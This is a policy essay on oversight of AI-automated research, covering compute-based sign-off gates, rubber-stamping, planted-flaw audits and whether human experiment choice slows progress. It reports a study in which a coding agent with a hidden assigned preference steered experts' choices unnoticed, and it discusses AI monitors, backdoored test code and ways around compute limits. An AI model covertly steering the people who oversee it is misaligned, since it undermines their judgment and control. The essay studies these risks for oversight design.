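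A sign-off requirement starting at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations would have missed most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a December 4 statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said that most of the year's Claude models used fewer operations than that, some of them far fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI to speed up that work. If it does, a fixed threshold would miss more capable models every year.

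According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training, so adding reinforcement learning to the count wouldn't bring these models over the threshold. The post calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A commenter replied that McCandlish was speaking of most models and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. If so, the gate would have covered the models that mattered most. But the commenter is guessing at numbers that Anthropic hasn't published, and a rule shouldn't depend on that guess.

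Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a regulatory threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which it expects to affect its own models more than most other developers'. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such a low cutoff could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. This objection is reasonable against a full set of safety regulations but much less persuasive against a sign-off gate, which requires two people to read a file. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about seven million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour, so a developer that can fund one can also afford the review.

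Another option is to set the limit by results. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. A laboratory would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, this would also apply to a laboratory that reached the same loss with fewer operations. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who otherwise thinks well of loss as a research tool, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to write code and solve science problems. A limit based on loss alone would therefore not apply to a model that became a much better researcher entirely through post-training.

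A developer can also easily avoid any limit on single runs by training one model in stages. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and later adds four rounds of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> each. The total is 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but no single run reaches 10<sup>26</sup>. This may be normal practice, since the commenter on LessWrong thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic are probably continuing to pre-train existing models. SB 53 adds later training to the original total, so this model would pass 10<sup>26</sup> in the first extra round. After that, however, even a tiny correction to the model would be over the limit.

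A sign-off gate would work better if it counted the operations since the last approval. If each approval covered the run the signers had seen plus at most 10<sup>25</sup> further operations, every extra round in the example would need a new signature, but a tiny correction would not. A laboratory could still reset the count by training a new model from scratch on the old model's outputs. The new model would benefit from the old one's training without inheriting its operation count, so the laboratory might not need another signature until promotion.

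Many small runs can also add up to a large one. A thousand experiments of 10<sup>22</sup> operations use as much computing as one run of 10<sup>25</sup>, and a set of agents could complete them without reaching any per-run limit. A laboratory has to add up all the computing on its cluster to notice this. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all its computing in chip-hours, recording details of each job such as its type, user, model and data. The scheduler could then give each project a monthly allowance and require a signature once it is used up.

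Such accounts are never exact. Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. On a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, 6% of a week's work is about a million chip-hours, or 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A hidden project using that much each week could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about seven weeks. A run at California's threshold would take more than a year at that rate, so the records would make it hard to hide. They would not make it hard to hide a run at the threshold Anthropic prefers.

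The promotion gate should cover all weights that will do research, write training data, or grade or filter it, however little computing their training took. Retraining an AI judge may take a few hundred chip-hours, but if that judge then grades the next model's answers, it influences everything the model learns from them. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats work that needs little computing as negligible under a limit on capabilities research. That exemption is sensible for a limit on overall progress, but it would be a mistake in a promotion gate.

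## Telling real human judgment from rubber-stamping

A security key proves who approved a training run, but not whether that person thought about it. Rubber-stamping (approval without independent judgment) would defeat both candidate tests and every sign-off gate, because they all depend on a human making the decision. A drafter needs to know how common rubber-stamping is likely to be and how an inspector could detect it.

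### Automation bias

People who work with a decision aid tend to follow it even when other evidence contradicts it, which human-factors researchers call automation bias. In a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described in 1999, people with a very reliable but imperfect aid monitored their instruments worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

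Expertise doesn't reliably protect people. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six people is a small group, but the site's other example supports the same conclusion. Manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students' valuations, though the agents largely denied being influenced while the students admitted it.

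Requiring a named signer is probably worthwhile, because accountability helps somewhat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But accountability doesn't give signers knowledge they lack. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes supervision harder partly because people lose skills they no longer practise. A signer who has stopped reading training code may check a plan carefully and still not know what to look for.

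### The trial behind the 86% figure

The trial mentioned earlier, in which people chose their agent's secretly favoured option 86% of the time, is the most relevant evidence for a laboratory because its participants were experts doing research with a coding agent. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused an outcome. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized advice for farms. They estimated how much the advice raised productivity and recommended whether to extend or end the programme.

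Before making a final recommendation, the participants had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each decision, and another determined which final recommendation it would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its position. The participants didn't know that it had an assigned preference.

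Participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time in the four decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had had no influence. This means they chose a given option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86 − 14 = 72). If nobody deliberately chose against the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those choices matched its preference by chance (72 + 14 = 86).

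The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much less certain, at 17 points with a p-value of 0.069. But in an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned to the agent correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore be able to steer a conclusion through a series of reasonable-looking choices about method, which may settle the answer before a signer sees the final proposal.

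Participants gave little sign of having noticed the agent's influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. An inspector will therefore learn very little by just asking researchers whether they made up their own minds.

Both options were defensible, so a busy analyst could reasonably accept the agent's suggestion. The agent also improved the work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The participants' choices affected no real farms, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. Even so, the trial counts against the experiment-choice test. Research often involves choosing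 between defensible experiments, and a laboratory could let people make every such choice while an agent's preferences determined most of the outcomes.

People can also follow advice to choose a plainly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people who consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Advisers that secretly promoted an inferior option multiplied the odds that people preferred it by five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants called these advisers helpful. But these people were choosing things like fitness trackers, and experts may be more careful with their own work.

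*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who did the same data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less. A laboratory that rewards people for finishing quickly discourages the checking that its sign-off gates depend on.

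### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He thinks the policies can make matters worse by legitimizing faulty systems, because an agency can point to the human in charge instead of showing that the system works. The agency can also blame that human when something goes wrong. By the same argument, a prohibition that exempts research with human approval might legitimize automated research without changing how anyone does it.

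There are good replies to this. Green was writing about government decisions, often made by officials with many cases and little time, whereas a laboratory could give two experts several days to consider one new model. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can be effective if the overseer has the power to intervene, enough access to information, self-control and the right intentions. *Comprehension Audits* adds that the obvious alternative, letting AI review AI, has not been proven adequate either.

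But these replies show only that oversight can work, and Green objects that policies assume it does. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that people can oversee it, and to submit both to public review. A drafter could adopt part of this by counting a human decision under either test only if the laboratory has recent evidence that its approvers reject bad proposals. The laboratory would then have to show that its oversight works, and an inspector could check the evidence.

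### How much people read

At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues take these figures largely from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the platform they cover produces 50 to 100 million a week, and people read about one in every one to two million.

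Reading all the flagged transcripts would be expensive but possible. At ten minutes each, 100,000 transcripts a week would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about 420 full-time staff. Reading every transcript, flagged or not, would take at least 200,000 people at that speed, so some automatic filter is unavoidable.

AI first filters and summarizes the flagged transcripts, so the 50 aren't a random sample. That should help, because if 100 of the 100,000 flags were serious, 50 random picks would include at least one only about 5% of the time, and even a mediocre filter would do better. But people then depend on the filter, and Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate either the summarizing or the human review that follows. OpenAI describes reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

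The figures show that these reviewers have little spare capacity. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at the present rate. At 50 flags a week, it would take almost two years. The figures don't show that Anthropic rubber-stamps its training runs, because these reviewers look for dangerous behaviour and don't approve research.

Reviewers in public software projects may examine changes less closely as the volume of work grows. *Comprehension Audits* analyses code changes in more than 2,000 AI-related repositories on GitHub. Among changes without detected AI use, the share formally reviewed by somebody other than the author stayed near 80% between early 2024 and mid-2026, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. For changes with detected AI use, comments fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate. Fewer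 comments might partly reflect better code, but a rule that required only a completed review would not have detected the decline.

### What approval logs can show

The cheapest check is the override rate, the share of AI proposals that people reject or substantially change. A laboratory can calculate it from its approval logs, but, like a record of picks from an AI's menu, a low rate can't by itself distinguish careless reviewers from good proposals. The rate is

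*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*,

where *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* is the share of bad ones that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of good ones they wrongly reject. Suppose 2% of proposals are bad. A team that catches 90% of them and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones has an override rate of 2.8%. A team that catches only 10% but wrongly rejects 2.6% of the good ones also has a rate of about 2.8%. The first team is an excellent safeguard, while the second is nearly useless.

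Requiring a minimum override rate would make this worse, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless proposals. A sudden fall in the rate is still a reason to investigate, especially if the laboratory's agents haven't changed.

Time spent per decision helps catch extreme cases. A 40-page training plan with 400 words a page takes over an hour to read at 240 words a minute, so someone who approves it in three minutes hasn't read it. But a long review doesn't prove that the reviewer exercised judgment, because people can leave a file open while they do something else. They can also work attentively and still defer to the AI. The participants in the farming trial spent about an hour on the analysis and mostly adopted the agent's preferences.

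### Planting flaws

An inspector can measure the catch rate directly by mixing bad proposals in with real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. Pistillo and colleagues suggest this for decisions that a company reserves for humans. They also suggest planting flaws throughout agents' work, such as code changes with a hidden backdoor, and measuring how many get past both AI monitors and people. Apollo Research has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors with planted failures. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the human reviewers who back up those monitors.

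Publishing only the combined result would be a mistake, because it doesn't show whether people are still catching any flaws. The same 5% of flaws get through whether monitors catch 75% and people catch 80% of the rest, or monitors catch 95% and people catch none.

Other industries have used such tests for years. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays and records how often the screeners notice them. American clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents only the testing body knows, and can face sanctions for poor results. In most specialties, a laboratory gets five samples three times a year and must score at least 80% to pass.

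Five samples are too few to judge a group of approvers on one occasion. Suppose a regulator wants to distinguish a group that catches 80% of planted flaws from one that catches 50%. The number caught follows a binomial distribution, which gives these error rates:

| Flaws planted | Caught to pass | Chance that a 50% group passes | Chance that an 80% group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 26% |
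| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 9% |
| 28 | 19 | 4% | 4% |

Keeping both error rates below 5% requires at least 28 planted flaws. The flaws have to differ, because 28 versions of one trick would mostly test whether the group knows that trick.

Planting test requests is practical only where approvals are frequent. A laboratory that handles 20 requests a week to scale up experiments could make one of them a test and reach the 28 it needs in 28 weeks. Weight promotions are much rarer. With 12 real promotions and three planted ones a year, reaching 28 planted promotions would take more than nine years. For promotions, a regulator would have to rely on practice cases, combine results from several companies or accept a less certain answer.

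The result also depends on who chooses the flaws. A company would be tempted to plant obvious ones, such as a training run with no stated purpose. An outside assessor could use harder ones, such as a data manifest that includes the final test questions, or a summary that leaves out the alignment tests a model failed. Specialists should first check that the flaws can be found, because missing an undetectable flaw is not evidence of rubber-stamping. The scheduler must also block any planted proposal that somebody approves.

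Neither option in the farming trial was wrong, so testing whether researchers catch obvious flaws won't reveal the kind of deference seen there. A laboratory could test for it by taking pairs of experiments that specialists consider equally good and randomly choosing which one the AI recommends. If researchers nearly always pick the recommended one, the AI is effectively choosing. The laboratory would lose little, since both experiments are worth running.

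### Behaving differently under test

Pistillo and colleagues accept that planted-flaw tests probably overstate how well reviewers do in real life, because people check more carefully when they think they are being tested. Clinical laboratories are also tempted to take extra care with test samples, and American rules require them to treat these samples like patients' samples and forbid them to send the samples elsewhere for analysis.

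Mixing unannounced test proposals with real ones reduces the problem. People who can't tell them apart have to treat every proposal as a possible test, and the extra care also protects against real flaws. But the laboratory has to keep testing, because people may become less careful when the tests stop.

Frequent planted flaws can also inflate the catch rate. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If truly dangerous proposals are very rare, people will probably miss a larger share of them than of the planted ones, so it makes sense to treat a measured catch rate as an upper limit. Catching only half the planted flaws indicates a serious problem, but a group that catches 90% may still miss many dangerous proposals.

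The test can also fail when an AI agent summarizes proposals for the signers. The agent may spot the planted flaw and mention it, in which case the result measures the agent's vigilance rather than the signers'. To avoid this, an assessor could plant some flaws in the summaries or insert them after the agent has finished.

### Comprehension audits

In the comprehension audits described earlier, outside experts question a research team as they would a doctoral student, to check whether anyone understood the work when they approved it. Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier laboratory.

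Under the procedure in *Comprehension Audits*, the auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and study its code and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or answer questions. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail.

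To pass, the team needs at least one person who can adequately answer each question. The standard is lower for questions about findings than for questions about design. The team can fail because of one critical gap. Anything that depends on the work, including internal use of a model, must then wait until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must undo the affected releases.

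The number of audits needed depends on how common failure is. If 25% of projects would fail, 17 random audits a quarter would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits would find one 58% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. The audits are better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding the one project that nobody understands, unless the auditors already have reason to suspect that project.

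Short notice makes it harder for team members to study up just before the meeting, and they have to say when an answer relies on something they learned after the work was finished. Auditors also look for evidence from the time of the approval, though an AI can write a convincing decision memo as easily as it writes code.

A more serious weakness for a sign-off rule is that a team can pass the audit if someone understood the proposal, even if the person who signed didn't. A drafter should require the signers to attend the audit and answer for the decision themselves. Even then, a signer may understand a proposal without having judged it independently. The participants in the farming trial remembered most of their decisions accurately and could give reasons for them, so many would probably have done well in an audit by using the agent's arguments.

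A pilot would take little labor by a frontier laboratory's standards. *Comprehension Audits* estimates that 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of staff time. A regulator could then use planted flaws to decide where to send the auditors. If a signer approved a proposal with a planted flaw, the auditors would start with the real proposals that person had approved that month.

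## Whether human choice of experiments slows AI research

Judging an experiment properly takes time, but how much the experiment-choice test would slow a laboratory depends on what already limits its research. The test could slow research a great deal if agents mostly wait for people to decide, but would slow it very little if they mostly wait for chips. If people choose better experiments than AI does, letting AI choose instead could slow research by wasting more runs.

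### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a calculation helps only as far as the other parts allow. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, and people spend one of them deciding what to try. AI speeds up the other nine days of work 20 times, so that work takes 0.45 days. The cycle now takes 1.45 days, 6.9 times faster than before, and deciding takes up 69% of it instead of 10%. The table gives the results for other cases.

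| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if *s* = 20 | Overall speed-up if *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 98% | 14.5 | 48 |
| 100% | 20 | 1,000 |

If people keep 2% of the work, the laboratory loses about a quarter of its possible speed when AI is 20 times faster, but more than 95% when AI is 1,000 times faster. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from the same law that each further handoff to AI brings a bigger gain than the last, so companies will find the remaining human steps increasingly hard to justify. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model in which the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks as technology improves. The experiment-choice test would legally require that share to stay above zero, and the resulting loss of speed would grow with every improvement elsewhere.

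But the formula assumes that human and machine steps run one after another. People could choose the next batch of experiments while agents work on the current one. The slower step would then determine how often a batch finishes. In the ten-day example, people need one day per batch and agents need 0.45 days, so the laboratory finishes a batch every day, ten times faster than before. If people needed 0.2 days, the agents would be the slower step, and human choice would not slow the research.

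The drawback of overlapping the steps is that people would choose each batch of experiments without seeing the latest results. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly argue that a bigger cluster of chips lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only a longer project gives it more rounds of learning from them.

The formula also treats every step except the human one as equally easy to speed up, which is wrong for any experiment that runs for days on chips.

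### Agents that wait for people

The best evidence that people are the bottleneck comes from a study of Anthropic's workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that human attention now limits what the company's agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports the study's finding that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input. On its own, this figure suggests that sessions could finish five times faster if agents never had to wait for input.

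Research would not necessarily go five times faster if agents never had to wait for people. By August 2026, interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. If those hours include waiting, each employee had on average about 1.2 agents working at a time (6 × 20%), while the rest waited for someone who was already busy. A waiting session takes up very little computing capacity, because the chips can do other work in the meantime. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

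Many of the waits probably have nothing to do with choosing experiments. An agent may stop to ask permission to edit a file, for example. Hochstein quotes an engineer who complains that agents present trivial requests and emergencies with the same urgency. A laboratory could remove all the trivial waits and still pass the experiment-choice test. The 80% is therefore an upper limit on the delay the test could cause in these sessions, and the real delay is probably much smaller.

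Agents are still idle some of the time when people are taken out of the process. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which one AI agent managed others that built 11 features of a phone app. The manager approved the plans and merged the finished work, yet the model was active for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. Tests and software builds took up some of the remaining time. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. One night of app development is weak evidence about AI research, but some of any agent's waiting is for other machines.

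Still, people at Anthropic seem to be short of time for decisions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that technical employees who don't manage anyone spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago, which may mean that more of their work is coordination and deciding. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Anthropic also says its staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue, so someone has to reject most of them.

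How much time the test would add depends on how much a person has to read before choosing. Hochstein repeats an estimate from the study that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week. A rule requiring people to read all of it would halt the work. But a two-page proposal takes about three minutes to read and perhaps an hour to think about.

If human decisions are the bottleneck, the test would slow research noticeably, and a drafter who fears fast progress might welcome that. But the delay wouldn't last, because a company could recover most of the lost time by making decisions carelessly. The more the test slows research, the more the regulator needs the checks on rubber-stamping.

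### Agents that wait for chips

Suppose the ten days in the earlier example consist of one day for people to choose experiments, five for them to write code and analyse results, and four for the experiments to run on chips. AI makes the coding and analysis 20 times faster but can't make the chips run faster. The cycle then takes 1 + 0.25 + 4 = 5.25 days. If AI also chooses the experiments, again at 20 times the speed, the cycle takes 4.3 days. Giving up human choice would save less than a day, or 18%.

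O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, thinks real laboratories are in roughly this position, because a team that writes its code in hours still needs chips, power and clean data to test an idea. O'Shei cites METR's assessment of Anthropic. Staff informally reported that AI tools had made them 12 times as productive, but the company's overall rate of progress had only about doubled. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, similarly argues that AI speeds up research work without adding chips or data, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Linch concludes that for progress to double, the work itself must have sped up by far more than a factor of two.

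Amdahl's law makes the two results compatible. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, the whole would go twice as fast. But the formula doesn't show whether the other 45% is time on chips, as O'Shei believes, or human decisions. The 12-fold figure may also be too high, since Anthropic acknowledges that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists five inputs that could hold research back: human labour, computing for experiments, computing for the agents' reasoning, data, and computing for the final training runs. The experiment-choice test would slow research a lot only if human labour is scarce.

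Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing *K* and research labour *L*, whether human or AI, into a total research effort:

*F* = [*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>,

where *γ* is the weight on computing. If *σ* is above 1, extra thought can make up for missing chips, for instance through a more careful selection of experiments. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of extra labour can lift.

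To see what this means for the test, suppose that AI would multiply a laboratory's research labour by 12 while its chips stay the same, and that waiting for human choices would cut the multiple to 6. With equal weights on computing and labour, total research effort would rise by these factors:

| *σ* | Labour multiplied by 12 | Labour multiplied by 6 | Loss from human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | None |
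| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 7% |
| 2.58 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 42% |

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. When they measured computing directly, they got 2.58. Experiments have to grow as frontier models grow, so they also measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. That gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 observations therefore support both the top and bottom rows of the table.

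The data aren't good enough to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a related problem with historical data on AI progress. Software and computing improved together, so gains that seem to come from better ideas may have needed the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps far more in large training runs than in small ones.

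The same paper describes how a laboratory might work around a shortage of chips. It could extrapolate better from small experiments, reduce the computing each experiment needs, move to methods that need less computing, or find improvements that need no experiments. Each would shorten the time spent running on chips, so human decisions would take up a larger share of the remaining time.

If chips are the main limit for now, a drafter who wants people to understand and steer the research can require them to choose the experiments without slowing it much, and a company's complaint that the rule would cripple it deserves scepticism. A chip shortage would also strengthen the earlier case for limiting chips as a way to slow progress. Pistillo and colleagues cite the AI researcher Noam Brown, who guessed that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power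 would probably make less progress than there is today.

### How much good choices are worth

Research taste is the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It affects the speed of research because good choices waste less chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn price an expert's time at $119 an hour and an H100 chip at $2.50 an hour. At those prices, four hours of an expert's thought cost $476, as much as 190 chip-hours. An experiment that occupies 1,000 chips for three days costs $180,000, so spending four hours of thought on each such experiment pays for itself if it prevents about one in 380 from being wasted. It would not be worth spending four hours on a ten-chip-hour experiment, which costs $25. This is another reason to let agents make small choices within a computing allowance and leave the large ones to people.

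The calculation assumes that the expert's thought adds something to the AI's. Anthropic still thinks people have better judgment than AI, including about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. IFP finds the evidence on AI's research taste less clear than the evidence on its software engineering.

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, the benchmark in which the best model needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts, measures one part of experimental taste. On its scale, a researcher with twice the taste reaches the same score in half the time on the same chip. By this measure, leaving the choice of experiments to experts on problems like those in TasteVal would make research about 2.3 times slower, even if the experts answered instantly. But Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, which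 the experiment-choice test would allow. The slowdown would be much smaller if a person took good advice from an AI, although always taking the advice would hardly count as choosing the experiments.

The models' advantage may also depend on having a clear score to aim for, which frontier research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of their problems to hide how they would score the results. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency on these problems fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four problems, the drop could be chance. The comparison is also unfair to the model, because the experts had worked with the scoring visible. If hiding the scoring also halved Opus 5.5's advantage, that model would be only slightly ahead of the experts.

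In the transcripts, the best human experts first measured how much a score varied by chance between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Mistaking chance for improvement does little harm on one chip, but a laboratory that scales up a lucky result could waste weeks on thousands of chips.

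Neither the models nor the experts came up with radically new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI to classify 540 of the models' final submissions and found no components that were new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72% of them combined known methods. People might contribute more when they choose the problem.

The 2025 essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* gives a reason AI could take longer to learn that kind of taste. To train a model to have good ideas, a laboratory needs to know which ideas were good, and the evidence is sparse and arrives long after the idea. It is much easier to train a model to write code, fix failed runs and spot odd data. The essay therefore predicts large gains from agents that shorten a researcher's wait for results while the researcher still chooses the experiments. Anthropic's partial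 answer is that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a laboratory could make a lot of progress with AI that never learns to pick great problems.

More reasoning may also make up for some missing taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it used chips 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. Models are also getting better at predicting experiment results, and a researcher who can predict a result needn't use chips to get it. In a test on 1,173 experiments, the trend across models had already closed half the gap between guessing that the score wouldn't change and making the best prediction that random variation allows.

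The test would constrain a laboratory only once its models chose experiments better than its staff did, because until then a sensible laboratory would leave the choice to people anyway. Models probably already choose better when experiments have a clear score. A drafter who cares about speed as well as control could therefore require people to choose the problems and the large, hard-to-score experiments, and let agents choose the rest.

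### A trial that would find the bottleneck

A laboratory could measure the cost of human choice directly by randomly dividing a set of similar projects into two groups. People would choose every experiment in one group, with advice from AI if they wanted it, and agents would choose in the other. All projects would have the same quota of chips, and the laboratory would judge progress on tests that the agents hadn't seen. For each group,

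progress per week = chip-hours used per week × progress per chip-hour.

The number of chip-hours used shows how much time the group lost to waiting for decisions, and the progress per chip-hour shows how good the decisions were. Each explanation of what limits research predicts a different result when the agents' figures are divided by the people's:

| What limits research | Ratio of chip-hours used | Ratio of progress per chip-hour |
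|---|---|---|
| People take too long to decide | Well above 1 | About 1 |
| Chips are scarce | About 1 | About 1 |
| Good judgment is scarce, and people have more of it | About 1 | Below 1 |

Agents could also use more chip-hours but make less progress with each. If they used 1.5 times as many chip-hours and made 0.8 times as much progress with each, they would be 1.2 times as fast overall, and the experiment-choice test would slow the laboratory by about a sixth on those projects.

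The laboratory could roughly estimate the first ratio without a trial. Its scheduler already records when each job starts and ends. If it also recorded when somebody chose the job, an inspector could see whether experiments mostly wait for a decision or, once chosen, for chips. These records would be much more informative than the 80% figure, which combines every kind of wait, but they wouldn't show whether the choices were good.

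For that, the trial would need a fair number of projects, because one model can be far better than people at one problem and far worse at another. With eight problems, Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the best model's advantage at between 1.15 and 4.37, and four times as many problems would narrow that range to roughly 1.6 to 3.2. Some of the projects should have no clear score, because people are most likely to be ahead on those. The laboratory would also have to repeat the trial every few months, because models' taste is improving so fast that a result that favoured people could be out of date within six months.

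## Fast self-improvement with humans still in charge

Having people choose the experiments may slow a laboratory somewhat, but AI could speed up the rest of the work by much more. A ban on autonomous research would then allow most of the acceleration that many of its supporters want to stop, as long as people stayed in charge. Anthropic is the best place to look for evidence, because people there still set the direction of research and an outside group has measured how fast its models are improving.

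### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to carry out its November 2026 assessment. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work at Anthropic lasted from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's researchers conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

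METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

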